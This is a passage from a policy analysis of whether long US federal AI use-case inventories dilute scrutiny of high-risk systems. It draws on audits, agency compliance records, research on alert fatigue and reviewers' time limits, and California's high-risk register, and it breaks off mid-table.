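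They also cite a randomised trial of public health messages, which is harder to dismiss. For each extra message a week, the odds that health workers remembered a message's content fell by 41%. More recent hospital research has also mostly found that alerts can be a burden. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review published in 2026, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, positive effects in 14 and mixed in four.

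A register doesn't interrupt anyone during an appointment, and its readers can choose when to open it, so it should be less tiring than a stream of alerts. But it is repetitive, with many entries for Copilot and uses that agencies list again each year. If these results carry over to registers, grouping the repeats would help reviewers stay attentive more than cutting the same number of unfamiliar entries would.

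Clinicians also seem to repeat their first decision about a reminder. When they dismissed it the first time, they dismissed later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first one. Repeating the decision will often have been correct, but a system in an annual register may have changed since the last edition. A reviewer who raised no concerns about a pilot last year needs to notice that the agency now uses it on the public, and a list of changes would make that much easier.

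### Less time can mean thinner reviews

In the capacity model, a full review always takes the same number of hours, so an office that runs short of time does fewer reviews. In practice, it might do the same number and spend less time on each. If screening takes four hours per entry, the office in the example has 5,556 hours left for reviews. It could review 139 systems fully, or it could spend about twelve and a half hours on each of the 445 and report them all as reviewed in its annual report.

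Patent examiners seem to miss more when they have less time for each application. The US Patent Office gives examiners less time per application each time it promotes them, and Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied the effect of this rule in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* In artificial intelligence, for example, examiners had 45.1 hours per application at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 at the highest. The researchers followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications and compared each examiner before and after promotion. The office assigns applications within a technology group more or less at random.

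As their time fell by about half, examiners became 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to grant a patent, depending on the method. They also searched less for earlier inventions themselves and made fewer objections that an invention was obvious, which take a long time to argue. The extra patents appear to have been worse, since owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

The top two promotions also let examiners sign off on some or all of their own work, which could make them more lenient. But in the simplest version of the analysis, 13.5 of the 19 points came before either of those promotions. Growing experience doesn't explain the pattern well either, because grant rates jumped at promotion and then gradually fell while examiners stayed at the highest grade.

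This is the strongest evidence here that a shortage of time weakens expert review, and it concerns full reviews, which matter most for dangerous AI. An examiner who finds no reason to refuse a patent has to grant it. Similarly, under the federal rules, an AI system generally stays in use unless somebody finds a problem. Under either arrangement, rushed reviewers approve more because they find fewer problems.

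The study doesn't show that a longer list causes the shortage. The Patent Office cut the time per application directly, whereas extra entries on an AI register reduce the time for each entry only if the same people have to deal with them. Reviewers of a register can also skip the boring entries, which patent examiners can't do with applications. In a later proposal for The Hamilton Project (2023), an economic policy group, Frakes and Wasserman recommended more time for examiners, especially senior ones. They also saw some value in a smaller intake, and proposed starting with limits on repeat applications.

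### Who chooses what to check

Reviewers of a register can skip entries, so the quality of their scrutiny depends heavily on how well they choose which ones to check. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, that compared an expert's choice of factories to inspect with random choice. The state's environmental regulator normally decides which factories to inspect. For a random set of factories, the researchers roughly doubled the rate of inspection and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random.

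Duflo and colleagues report in the 2014 version that factories in the experiment were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution rules. But the extra inspections made the regulator no more likely to identify extreme polluters, and they improved compliance only slightly.

The explanation seems to be that the regulator was already good at choosing which factories to inspect. When it made its own choices, it inspected half of the factories less than once a year but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a statistical model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. That ratio comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the disappointing result of the extra visits, which they observed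 directly.

For AI registers, this counts against any rule that gives every entry equal attention. A law that required an agency to spend an hour on each of 3,611 entries would probably produce many minor findings and few important ones. It is weaker evidence against listing all those entries, because the extra inspections in Gujarat came on top of the normal ones, so the experiment didn't test whether inspecting harmless factories takes time away from dirty ones. The regulator could also send ten inspections to one factory and none to another only because it knew that both existed.

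An AI reviewer may also have less to go on than a factory inspector. Smoke and waste water give some clue to how much a factory pollutes, yet Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The federal inventory doesn't even include the impact assessments.

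## Did long inventories cause US agencies to miss their safeguards deadline?

Long inventories probably didn't cause agencies to miss the deadline in most cases. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the seven minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) missed that deadline with only 29 entries in its inventory and one high-impact use in operation, while Veterans Affairs reported finishing with 90 high-impact uses in operation. The evidence is thin, though, and something like dilution may have happened at NASA and the FBI.

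FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what 28 agencies had done by early April. The Department of Labor said it had fully complied and had paused or dropped anything that fell short. Its updated inventory labels only one use high-impact, a tool that removes personal information. The State Department had retired one of its three high-impact uses, and its entries for the other two gave no information about an appeal process. Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no updates.

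The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, so by their own account they had no safeguards to finish. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to end any use for non-compliance, but its inventory does not sort uses by risk, so outsiders can't tell which ones the deadline applied to.

### What the 85% figure measures

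On 15 April 2026, twelve days after the deadline, Brookings reported that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards. It counted an entry as incomplete if even one safeguard was missing or "in process", so an entry with eight finished fields and one unfinished field counted the same as an empty one. This standard is strict but fair, because an unfinished safeguard does not yet protect anyone from a tool already in use.

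The figure probably describes the situation before the deadline. Brookings's totals match those in OMB's consolidated file, in which, according to AI Analytics, agencies reported each safeguard as established for at most 47 high-impact uses. Veterans Affairs alone claimed to have complied for 90 by early April, so the file must be older than the department's update.

The Veterans Affairs update added new sections for the safeguards, which suggests that the department's earlier version had none. If so, all of the roughly 94 high-impact uses then listed as deployed would have counted as incomplete. The rest of the government had 230 high-impact uses, many of them not in operation. Even if all of those had been deployed and incomplete, Veterans Affairs would account for 29% of the incomplete entries, and its real share was probably much larger. A good part of the 85% may therefore reflect sections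 missing from one department's inventory, which it added a few weeks later. There does not appear to be a newer government-wide figure.

In AI Analytics's count, about 318 of the 445 high-impact entries (71%) give no answer for any given safeguard. This figure is easy to misread because it includes uses that agencies have not deployed, for which they may leave the fields empty. For example, FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* points out that the US Marshals Service left every safeguard field blank for Amazon's Rekognition software, which it is considering as a way to find duplicate prisoner records. The tool was still in development or acquisition.

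The answers agencies gave are more worrying than the blanks. They reported 37 impact assessments as established and 91 as in progress. They also reported 16 established appeal processes and 78 in progress, and said an appeal was not applicable to another 34 uses.

### How the agencies compare

The ideal test would compare the length of each agency's list with its share of missing fields. AI Analytics does not break down missing fields by agency, so the table shows list length alongside what each agency had reported by April or later. The counts come from AI Analytics, and the last column from FedScoop's reporting.

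| Agency | All entries | High-impact | Other entries | Safeguards for deployed high-impact uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 445 | No update in early April |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 424 | Monitoring and independent review unfinished in April |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 152 | All nine fields complete for 90 uses in April |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 311 | Two deployed uses, both relabelled as not high-impact by April |
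| Justice | 314 | 114 | 200 | No update by August |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 183 | No update until July, when most fields had answers |
| State | 60 | 3 | 57 | Partly done in April, with no appeal process listed |
| EPA | 29 | 2 | 27 | One deployed use, unfinished in April |

Long inventories were probably not the main reason agencies missed the deadline. The State Department and the EPA had the two shortest inventories in the table, and neither had finished by the deadline. Veterans Affairs had the third-longest inventory and by far the most high-impact uses, and it completed its fields on time.

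However, Veterans Affairs is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because dilution is about low-risk entries and the department has only 152 entries without the high-impact label, fewer than Justice or Homeland Security. The five agencies with more such entries either missed the deadline, posted no update or avoided it by relabelling entries. Someone who believes in dilution could reasonably say they would expect this.

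Long inventories are a less convincing explanation for the small agencies. At two hours per form, the invented figure used earlier, the EPA's 27 other entries would take 54 hours to fill in, spread over a year and probably several offices. That is unlikely to have stopped the agency from finishing the safeguards for a single system. The EPA said it was still "coordinating across internal offices" to confirm the status of its uses, which sounds more like slow administration than a team overloaded with paperwork. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* shows that the agency published its list on 10 February, nearly two weeks late, then posted new files on 7 April and 4 May.

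Agencies had also fallen behind before their lists doubled in length in 2025, so that growth can't have started the problem. Of the 227 uses with a risk label in the first 2024 count, 206 (91%) received extensions of up to a year, according to MeriTalk. That list had 1,757 entries, less than half as many as the 2025 one. Agencies most often needed more time for independent evaluations, impact assessments and measures against emerging risks, which all require expert work on one system at a time. This doesn't show that length never mattered, because an extension isn't the same as a missing field and lists had already grown a lot between 2023 and 2024.

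Comparing eight agencies can't establish whether long inventories caused missed deadlines. The agencies differ in size, budget, mission and experience with AI, and none publishes how many people review high-impact systems or how many hours they spend on it. The best natural experiment would be an agency whose inventory suddenly grew because of a rule change while its use of AI stayed the same. NASA fits, but it had no high-risk uses in 2024, so there is no earlier performance to compare with.

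### What a completed field is worth

The table also relies on agencies' own answers, and a filled-in field does not prove that a safeguard is adequate or even that anyone has checked it. NASA's spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails in place, but its updated inventory listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as not completed.

Veterans Affairs has the best record in the table, with every field completed for 90 systems, but its inspector general, VA OIG, still found gaps in June 2026. The department's doctors use general-purpose AI chat tools, and VA OIG recommended that the department define which clinical uses are allowed and who oversees them. It also asked the department to consider whether safeguards for other high-impact tools, such as software that writes appointment notes, should apply to these chat tools.

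An agency that leaves a field blank may still have the safeguard in place. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had described its protections for veterans in more detail in 2024 than in its 2025 release. She accepted that the department might still be taking the same care without publishing it, but said the missing detail gave her much less confidence.

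Veterans Affairs may also have finished because it had a head start. It already had 145 high-risk uses in 2024, so it had more practice than most agencies. Some of its tools help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and such medical software usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. The department may therefore have started with test results that the buyer of a new policing app would not have.

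### Where dilution is most plausible

M-25-21 requires impact assessments only for high-impact AI, but Dooren, NASA's spokeswoman, told FedScoop that the agency had completed one for every use case. NASA therefore assessed hundreds of research projects while leaving the independent review of its only high-impact system unfinished. If the same people were responsible for both, this is very close to diluting scrutiny of the high-impact system.

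It isn't public whether they were the same people. NASA also used the assessments to rule out the three uses it had flagged as potentially high-impact. It could have gotten most of that benefit with far less work by quickly screening the full list and properly assessing only the three or four doubtful cases. So even if this is dilution, NASA's decision to assess everything in depth caused more of it than the requirement to list everything.

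The FBI sends every use of AI through one review board, which tests it in several environments. In August, the bureau's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said it had 139 approved use cases, although its January inventory had listed 50 (FedScoop, *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed*, 2026). Nine of the 50 were deployed and high-impact, and the FBI had not completed any of the required safeguards for them when it published the list.

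In an earlier audit, the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) warned that changing policy could create a backlog of uses waiting for approval by the FBI's AI Ethics Council. The inspector general also found that the FBI had trouble paying for, hiring and keeping technical staff. If the council has too few experts and 139 uses to approve, it might well have little time left for the nine that matter most.

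A shorter public inventory would not have helped the board. The FBI has to approve a tool before using it whether or not the tool appears in the inventory, and the board had approved far more uses than the bureau had published. The board's workload grew because the FBI wanted to use more AI. Noyes said the bureau had started to sort uses by risk, which should help more than leaving low-risk uses out of the inventory.

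### Mobile Fortify

ICE started using Mobile Fortify, its face-matching app, on 20 May 2025, less than seven weeks after OMB set out the minimum practices. ICE could therefore have planned for the safeguards from the first day, rather than having to add them to an old system.

By the time the app appeared in the inventory in January 2026, agents were using it in one of the largest immigration operations in the country. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes how agents in Minnesota scanned the faces of people they met and searched for matches in several government databases. Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests, but it is unclear how many involved the app. Gurmu and colleagues are critics of the operation, but the department's own inventory entry confirms that the app was in use.

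According to the same entry, ICE had not finished the impact assessment, had no appeal process or fail-safe, and had not completed its protocols for monitoring harm to privacy and civil rights. MeriTalk reports that ICE was also still working on sufficient training for the people who operate the app, and that an independent evaluation was under way.

ICE kept the app in use after the April deadline. Homeland Security's updated inventory, dated 12 June and reported on by FedScoop in July, still lists it as deployed. The department may have finished the safeguards by April and been slow to publish them. If it had not finished them, the rules required ICE to stop using the app. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that people should have "pretty big questions" about what happened between April and July.

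The new entry answers the monitoring question with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but gives no results or error rate, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The entry also states that ICE does not train, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to Customs and Border Protection (CBP). So ICE, whose agents act on the matches, depends on CBP to know how often the matches are wrong. Biometric Update noted that the January inventory did not describe how the app connects to CBP's databases or affects what happens to people afterwards.

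In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude that DHS and ICE fell short of even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. Their conclusion concerns an entry that was labeled high-impact and had answers in its safeguard fields, so a reader who only counted blanks would have found little wrong with it.

Reporters had written about Mobile Fortify and senators had complained about it months before the department listed it, and the entry carried the right label when it appeared, so the length of the list did not hide the app. Dilution could still explain the unfinished safeguards if other entries took up the time of the people who were supposed to review the app. But ICE added 25 uses to the inventory between July 2025 and January 2026, including tools that sort tips and examine data from people's phones.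 If the reviewers were overloaded, serious new tools like these are a likelier cause than email sorters.

A shortage of reviewers also can't explain why ICE started using the app before they had finished. If an agency requires review before deployment, having too few reviewers delays its tools. ICE deployed the app on time even though the review was late, which suggests that the review could not delay deployment. Removing every mundane entry from the department's inventory would not have changed that.

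### Shutdowns, staff and late guidance

Homeland Security has a better excuse than most agencies because two shutdowns disrupted its work. The first lasted 43 days in the autumn of 2025, and the second, a partial shutdown, had lasted more than 50 days when FedScoop reported on the deadline the following April. Together they took up about a quarter of the year that agencies had to comply. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse for missing a legal obligation that everyone knew was coming. The shutdowns also don't explain Mobile Fortify's first four months of use, which came before either of them.

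The first shutdown did make the inventory and the safeguards compete for officials' time. Agencies originally had to publish their inventories by 2 December 2025, four months before the safeguards deadline. Because of the shutdown, the administration moved the inventory deadline to 28 January but left the safeguards deadline unchanged, which cut the gap to about nine weeks. Officials responsible for both may have spent the winter on inventory forms instead of safeguards. This is the most plausible way the inventory could have caused delays across the government, and the effect would have been worse for agencies with long lists. Setting the deadlines further apart would solve the problem without removing any entries.

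Staff losses are a more general explanation. Brookings found 318 federal job adverts that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 from the start of 2025 until March 2026 for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. At least a quarter of the AI adverts since 2016 dated from 2024 or later, which means many recruits would still have been on probation, and easy to dismiss, when the administration cut the workforce in early 2025. Brookings could not tell how many of them left.

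Job adverts are a poor measure of review staff because most AI specialists build systems rather than check them. But agencies named a lack of AI talent and limited resources as barriers in their 2025 compliance plans. In February 2025, before both shutdowns, Homeland Security's inspector general urged the department to give its civil rights office adequate resources for overseeing AI and to decide which optional privacy reviews to do first, according to Biometric Update.

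A staff shortage can make dilution worse because, as the earlier example showed, extra entries matter much more to an office of four than to an office of ten. If an agency lost half its reviewers and its list doubled, the public data would not show which change did more damage. At the EPA and the State Department, though, the staff shortage would have to explain nearly all of the delay, because those agencies had so little to screen.

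Late guidance is a weaker explanation for the missed deadline. OMB's public instructions for the 2025 inventory are dated 22 December 2025, but they mainly tell agencies how to report. The safeguards had been public since 3 April 2025, and most of them resemble those the Biden administration issued in March 2024, so agencies had two years to prepare for something very similar. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2026) does list unclear requirements, fewer resources and ideological pressure among the causes of what it calls "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". Confusion over the forms could easily produce odd or empty fields, but it is a less convincing reason for having no appeal process.

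### Weak enforcement and unused waivers

Agencies that couldn't apply a safeguard could in some cases have their chief AI officer waive it, but FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was one of the only agencies with a waiver in use. The department had waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that draws lessons from document searches. But it had also labelled the tool not high-impact, in which case it wouldn't have needed a waiver.

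Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common and thinks they could show how well agencies are managing risk. An agency has to justify a waiver in writing and report it to OMB, but it can miss the deadline without doing either. As long as missing the deadline has no consequences, officials have little reason to ask for a waiver. Some agencies also avoided the requirements by relabelling a system or moving it back to trial status, which takes less effort than building an appeal process.

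Weak enforcement explains how agencies could miss the deadline and keep using their systems. Justice, with 114 high-impact entries, had still not posted an update in August, and there is no public sign that OMB made it switch any system off. But weak enforcement doesn't explain why Veterans Affairs finished and Justice didn't, since OMB was responsible for enforcing the rules at both.

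## What do government auditors say went wrong?

Auditors mostly blame missing procedures, misread instructions and a shortage of experts. GAO, Congress's auditor, does not list the number of entries among the causes of bad inventories. This is only weak evidence against dilution, because GAO checked whether inventories were complete and correct and did not measure how much time anyone spent on high-risk systems.

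### Errors in the first inventories

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the broadest audit, covered 23 civilian agencies and their inventories for fiscal year 2022. Auditors compared each inventory with the official instructions, ran electronic tests for obvious errors and asked officials to explain the results. Twenty agencies had reported 1,241 uses of AI, only about 200 of them in operation. The other three said they had no AI.

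Five agencies had given complete information for every entry: the Social Security Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the National Science Foundation, and the departments of Justice and Education. The other 15 had at least one of these faults:

| Fault | Agencies | Entries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Missing details, or answers that were not among the options | 15 | 497 had no valid stage of development |
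| Research projects that the rules excluded | 9 | 277 |
| Uses that were not AI | 2 | At least 15 |
| Duplicates | 4 | At least 8 |

22% of the entries were research projects that should not have been there. If long lists waste reviewers' time, these entries wasted it needlessly, although OMB has since narrowed the research exemption and many similar projects now belong on the list. NASA had 390 entries in 2022, 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025, so the growth in 2025 mostly returned its list to its 2022 size.

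Officials told GAO that staff had made mistakes, had read the instructions differently, or had expected a project to move to another stage soon. Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development because none of the stages on the form fitted its tools and there was no "other" option. The State Department had listed research projects because it expected them to come into use eventually. Nobody is on record as blaming the number of entries, though GAO mentions "other reasons" without listing them all.

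The two longest inventories, from NASA and the Department of Commerce, each had three of the four faults, as did the one from Homeland Security, which published only 21 uses that year. Longer lists would also do worse on this test even if the people who wrote them were just as careful, because a single bad entry was enough to fail. If 2% of entries have a fault, a list of ten has an 82% chance of having none, while a list of 390 has less than a 0.1% chance.

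GAO made 35 recommendations, including 15 that an agency complete its inventory and follow the instructions. It did not recommend shortening the list, although following the instructions meant removing research. By July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations, and none of those four concerned an inventory.

GAO still listed all 15 inventory recommendations as open in April 2026. This probably makes the agencies look worse than they are, because GAO's progress notes date from 2024 and the agencies have since published new inventories under new rules. But the notes don't suggest much urgency. Homeland Security sent GAO its 2023 inventory, which still had gaps. Transportation sent one that followed the previous year's instructions, and the Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but didn't provide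 a copy.

### Homeland Security's two cybersecurity entries

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) looked closely at the two cybersecurity entries in the list of 21 AI uses that Homeland Security published in 2022. Officials told the auditors that one entry, Automated Scoring and Feedback, was not AI. The department had reviewed uses before listing them but never confirmed that they were AI. At ten minutes per entry, one person could have checked the whole list in three and a half hours, so its length is a poor explanation for the mistake.

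The other entry was a tool that detects personal information so that the department doesn't share it unnecessarily. GAO tested the tool against 11 practices from GAO's framework for responsible AI. The department had fully followed four and partly followed five. It had not followed the other two, which were documenting where the tool's data came from and assessing whether the data were reliable.

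A reader of the inventory could hardly have spotted either problem, because the form at the time required little more than a name, a contact, a summary and a stage of development. The audit took 17 months. Much of that time must have gone on GAO's own procedures, but it gives some idea of how much more work a full review takes than a quick look at an entry.

Federal News Network asked Candice Wright, a GAO director, whether the false entry pointed to a problem across the government. She said it raised the question of whether more should be done to check agencies' submissions. Her caution was appropriate after a check of two entries, but the State Department had also had to remove 15 uses that were not AI.

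Homeland Security's own inspector general later credited the department with issuing guidance, appointing a chief AI officer and setting up a task force, but still wanted it to do more, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*.

### Systems that never reached a list

An auditor can use an inventory to check the systems listed in it, but needs another method to find unlisted ones. In June 2021, before agencies had published their first inventories, GAO surveyed facial recognition at federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Twenty of these agencies owned facial recognition systems or used those of others, including states, local governments and non-government bodies.

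Most of the agencies did not track which outside systems their staff used, or the risks of using them. GAO told 13 agencies to start, and its audit of the inventories reported that ten were tracking the systems by November 2023. Mundane entries can't have distracted anyone from these systems, because there was no list of them. Purchasing records wouldn't necessarily have revealed this use either, because an officer can search another organisation's database without the agency buying anything.

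Agencies can also acquire AI through purchases that nobody thought of as AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how the General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance and got a customer service chatbot it hadn't asked for. The chatbot is presumably harmless, but it shows why an agency that wants a complete list of its AI has to keep asking its offices what they use.

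### Would these audits have noticed dilution?

GAO's inventory audits would probably not detect whether broad registration dilutes scrutiny of high-risk systems. They compare entries with rules, so a missing contact name counts as the same kind of fault for an email sorter as for a policing tool. To detect dilution, auditors would need to know how many hours staff spent filling in entries, screening them and reviewing high-risk systems, and how those hours changed as the list grew. They would also need some measure of what the reviewers missed.

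In its 2023 audit, GAO could not easily have checked whether high-risk systems got less attention, because agencies did not yet have to label inventory entries by risk. The inventories were also much shorter then, averaging 62 entries per agency. Even if GAO had ruled out overload in 2022, that would be weak evidence about 2025, when the federal inventory was almost three times as long.

The officials' explanations are still some evidence about whether volume was the problem. When GAO asked why their inventories were faulty, they mostly said they had misread the form or made a mistake, although having too many entries to check would have been a fairly sympathetic excuse. The nearest thing to a complaint about volume is the Justice Department inspector general's warning about the FBI's approval backlog, which a shorter inventory would not have reduced.

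GAO could investigate dilution properly if Congress asked it to, because it can question officials and look at internal records. It could start by asking whether the same people at NASA were responsible for both the research assessments and the unfinished independent review.

### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA) has a very short inventory and a very poor record of maintaining one. Its case is the best test of whether a short list brings close scrutiny, and the answer seems to be no.

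In November 2020, the agency and a contractor introduced a machine-learning tool to help review pandemic loans. It rated loan forgiveness applications by fraud risk and cleared batches of loans that earlier checks had flagged but that looked low-risk. According to GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025), those checks flagged about 2 million of the 5.1 million loans from the programme's first round. The tool may therefore have affected a very large number of decisions.

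Yet the SBA was one of the three agencies that told GAO in the 2023 audit that they had no AI. GAO recorded that answer, and the tool came up only when auditors examined how the agency handled loan fraud. MeriTalk reported that GAO criticized the agency for never listing the tool. SBA officials later explained in GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* that they had not asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office.

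In 2024 the SBA introduced a central form for every office to report its AI, and it drew up an internal list of 21 uses. Some of these may have been new, but the agency had listed none before it started asking every office, so it had probably missed a few. The agency said on its website that it would publish the list by December 2024, but it did not.

Officials could not tell GAO why they hadn't published it, or whether they had sent it to OMB. Nobody had documented the decisions, and the staff responsible had left. In February 2026 the agency was still working out who should do the job.

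The SBA paused all its AI in March 2025 to review it against new executive orders. It missed the January 2026 deadline for inventories, as FedScoop reported, and published its first one on 12 March. The inventory had seven entries, all started since the pause. Officials said they were early trials with no end users.

But in January 2026 the agency also signed a $300,000 contract with the data-analysis company Palantir for a trial of fraud detection in pandemic loans. This is the unlisted trial that the SBA's inspector general considers high-impact. The agency could fairly say that January was too late for a 2025 inventory, but it has less excuse for its procedures. Bracken reports that in September it had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board.

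M-25-21 presumes that AI for detecting benefit fraud is high-impact, and SBA's use of a model to flag loans as fraudulent is very close to that. SBA managers' best argument against the label would be that a flag only prompts a person to look at the loan, so the AI's output is not the "principal basis" for any decision. However, a flag could also start an investigation of somebody who has done nothing wrong.

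The question became more pressing in July, when SBA (2026) announced that it was expanding the work and making the pilot a formal collaboration. The agency now uses the software to "identify, investigate, and help prosecute fraud", so the exemption for small, short pilots would be much harder to justify.

Anyone could have read all seven SBA entries in about an hour and learned nothing about the Palantir trial. The list was short because the agency was bad at finding and reporting its AI, so its length didn't draw attention to the riskiest system. This is a serious problem for proposals to improve scrutiny by shortening lists, unless they also say who will make sure the right systems are included.

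The SBA case doesn't completely refute dilution. In the capacity model, an office with almost no hours can review almost nothing, whether its list has seven entries or 400. An agency that can't manage seven entries probably couldn't cope with 400 either, as a proponent of dilution could point out, but the SBA would need staff and a procedure before the length of its list made much difference.

GAO told the agency to define who is responsible for the inventory and to document how those people make decisions. The inspector general asked for a process to collect every use of AI in the agency and a better way to identify the high-impact ones. Neither seems to have worried that collecting every use would reduce scrutiny of the fraud tool.

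### Three million fraud referrals

The SBA also provides the closest example in these audits of reviewers receiving more reports than they could use, though these reports were about suspected fraud. The agency referred 2.46 million blocked applications and 520,000 funded loans and grants from its pandemic disaster-loan programme to its inspector general. Officials in the inspector general's office told GAO that about 2 million of these referrals were useless because they were duplicates, were wrong, or had too little information to investigate.

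GAO concluded that investigators could not fully pursue likely fraud without a better process. But it blamed the quality of the referrals and the lack of any agreement between the agency and its inspector general on what a referral should contain. It recommended a plan for making referrals but did not recommend limiting their number.

The agency took a very different approach to its other big pandemic programme, which helped businesses pay their staff. It referred about 54,000 of those loans with complete case memos and supporting documents. GAO doesn't compare how many prosecutions each approach produced, so we can't say how much better the second one worked, but the inspector general's officials said they found detailed referrals the most useful.

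Referrals are alarms, like the bank reports in Takáts's model, so they are only loosely comparable to entries in a register. Still, the comparison suggests that an overseer should fix duplicates and uninformative fields before deciding that a register is too long. Three million good referrals would still have been far too many to investigate, but investigators could have sorted them by the amount of money at stake.

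### Scarce experts and 94 requirements

GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025, from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. No single agency has to meet all of them, since 15 fall on OMB alone and others on bodies such as the Department of Commerce. GAO groups ordinary agencies' duties under nine headings, and the annual inventory is only one of those. The others include writing an AI strategy, updating policies, and making sure contracts for language models follow the administration's "unbiased AI principles".

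GAO listed these duties without measuring how long they take, so the count can't show whether they crowd out reviews of high-risk systems or how much of the burden comes from the inventory. Anyone who wants to free up a chief AI officer's time should probably look at the other eight headings too. Congress may soon add to these duties. In May, a House committee advanced a bill that would require the SBA to report on its AI every year, although the SBA already has to do so.

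OMB has a duty to "obtain and review" the inventories, but in its instructions to agencies it promises only to help check the form of their submissions. OMB officials declined to meet GAO's auditors and did not respond when GAO asked for comments on a draft.

A shortage of experts is a more direct threat to full reviews. For its 2026 audit of AI purchases, GAO spoke to officials at five agencies, including Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, which together hold 61% of the high-impact entries in the 2025 inventory. All five said they had limited access to specialists such as data scientists. Veterans Affairs staff buying an automated decision tool struggled to set criteria for comparing bids. Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency reported delays on a system for spotting unusual network activity.

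The agreement among the five is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because GAO selected problems that most of them had raised and then checked those with all five. The audit is also about buying AI rather than reviewing it, and GAO warns that its sample of 13 purchases is not representative. Still, an agency that can't find a data scientist to help choose a system will probably struggle to find one to review it.

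More staff time would not solve every problem either, because a contract can limit what testing an agency can require. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to quickly get a tool that helps communities plan for disasters. Officials told GAO that, as a result, they couldn't require the supplier to test the planning features after the award.

The purchasing audit also shows how people with limited time can use a long register. Auditors wanted a varied sample of purchases that included high-impact systems, so for the civilian agencies they searched public inventories, OMB's combined list from December 2024 and news reports. They chose Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs partly because those departments had many high-impact uses. The thousand or more low-risk entries on OMB's list don't seem to have hindered them. But one of the nine civilian purchases was missing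 from the public inventory, and the agency's leaders had to suggest it. The other four purchases came from the Defense Department, which doesn't have to publish an inventory, so auditors chose them from a classified list.

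## What happens when only systems judged high-risk must be listed or checked?

California tried listing only high-risk systems, the obvious remedy if long lists waste reviewers' time, and its list was empty in the first year.

A 2023 California law requires the state's Department of Technology to report every year on the high-risk "automated decision systems" that state agencies use, buy, develop or propose. The definition is fairly wide, covering software that assists or replaces human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including those about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. A tool that only assists can count, whereas under the federal rules its output has to be a "principal basis" for the decision. But agencies apply the definition themselves, and they don't have to report a system they think falls outside it.

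### California's empty list

Officials emailed 204 agencies in 2024 and got answers from 198, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). None reported a high-risk system.

The news site CalMatters pointed out hard-to-believe answers from two state agencies. The corrections department scores most prisoners on how likely they are to reoffend, partly with COMPAS, a tool that has faced accusations of racial bias for years. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had used Thomson Reuters software to score claims for fraud. In late 2020 it paused payments to 1.1 million people after the software scored them, and a state analysis later found that 600,000 of their claims were legitimate. The department wouldn't tell CalMatters whether it still used the software.

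Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said his department left agencies to interpret the law and didn't know which algorithms they were using. "I only know what they report back up to us," he told CalMatters. The legislature's staff had estimated that assessing the state's algorithms for consequential decisions would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat couldn't fully explain this, but suggested that agencies might be considering systems for the future. That may be true of some systems, but it can't explain the missing entry for COMPAS.

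The capacity example earlier assumed that owners would list 60% of their high-risk systems on a narrow register. The broad register allowed reviews of 31% of those systems even when screening took four hours per entry, so it would be better than a narrow register on which owners listed fewer than 31%. The threshold is about 35% for the office of four people with half-hour screening, compared with the 0% that California's agencies volunteered.

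### What changed in the second survey

The legal definition stayed the same in 2025, but the answers changed a lot. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* covers 182 agencies, of which 175 submitted surveys. The other seven had an exception, mostly because another agency had answered for them. Four agencies reported eight systems between them: six in use, one in development and one abandoned trial. These are the six in use:

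| System | Agency | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Which rehabilitation programmes a prisoner needs |
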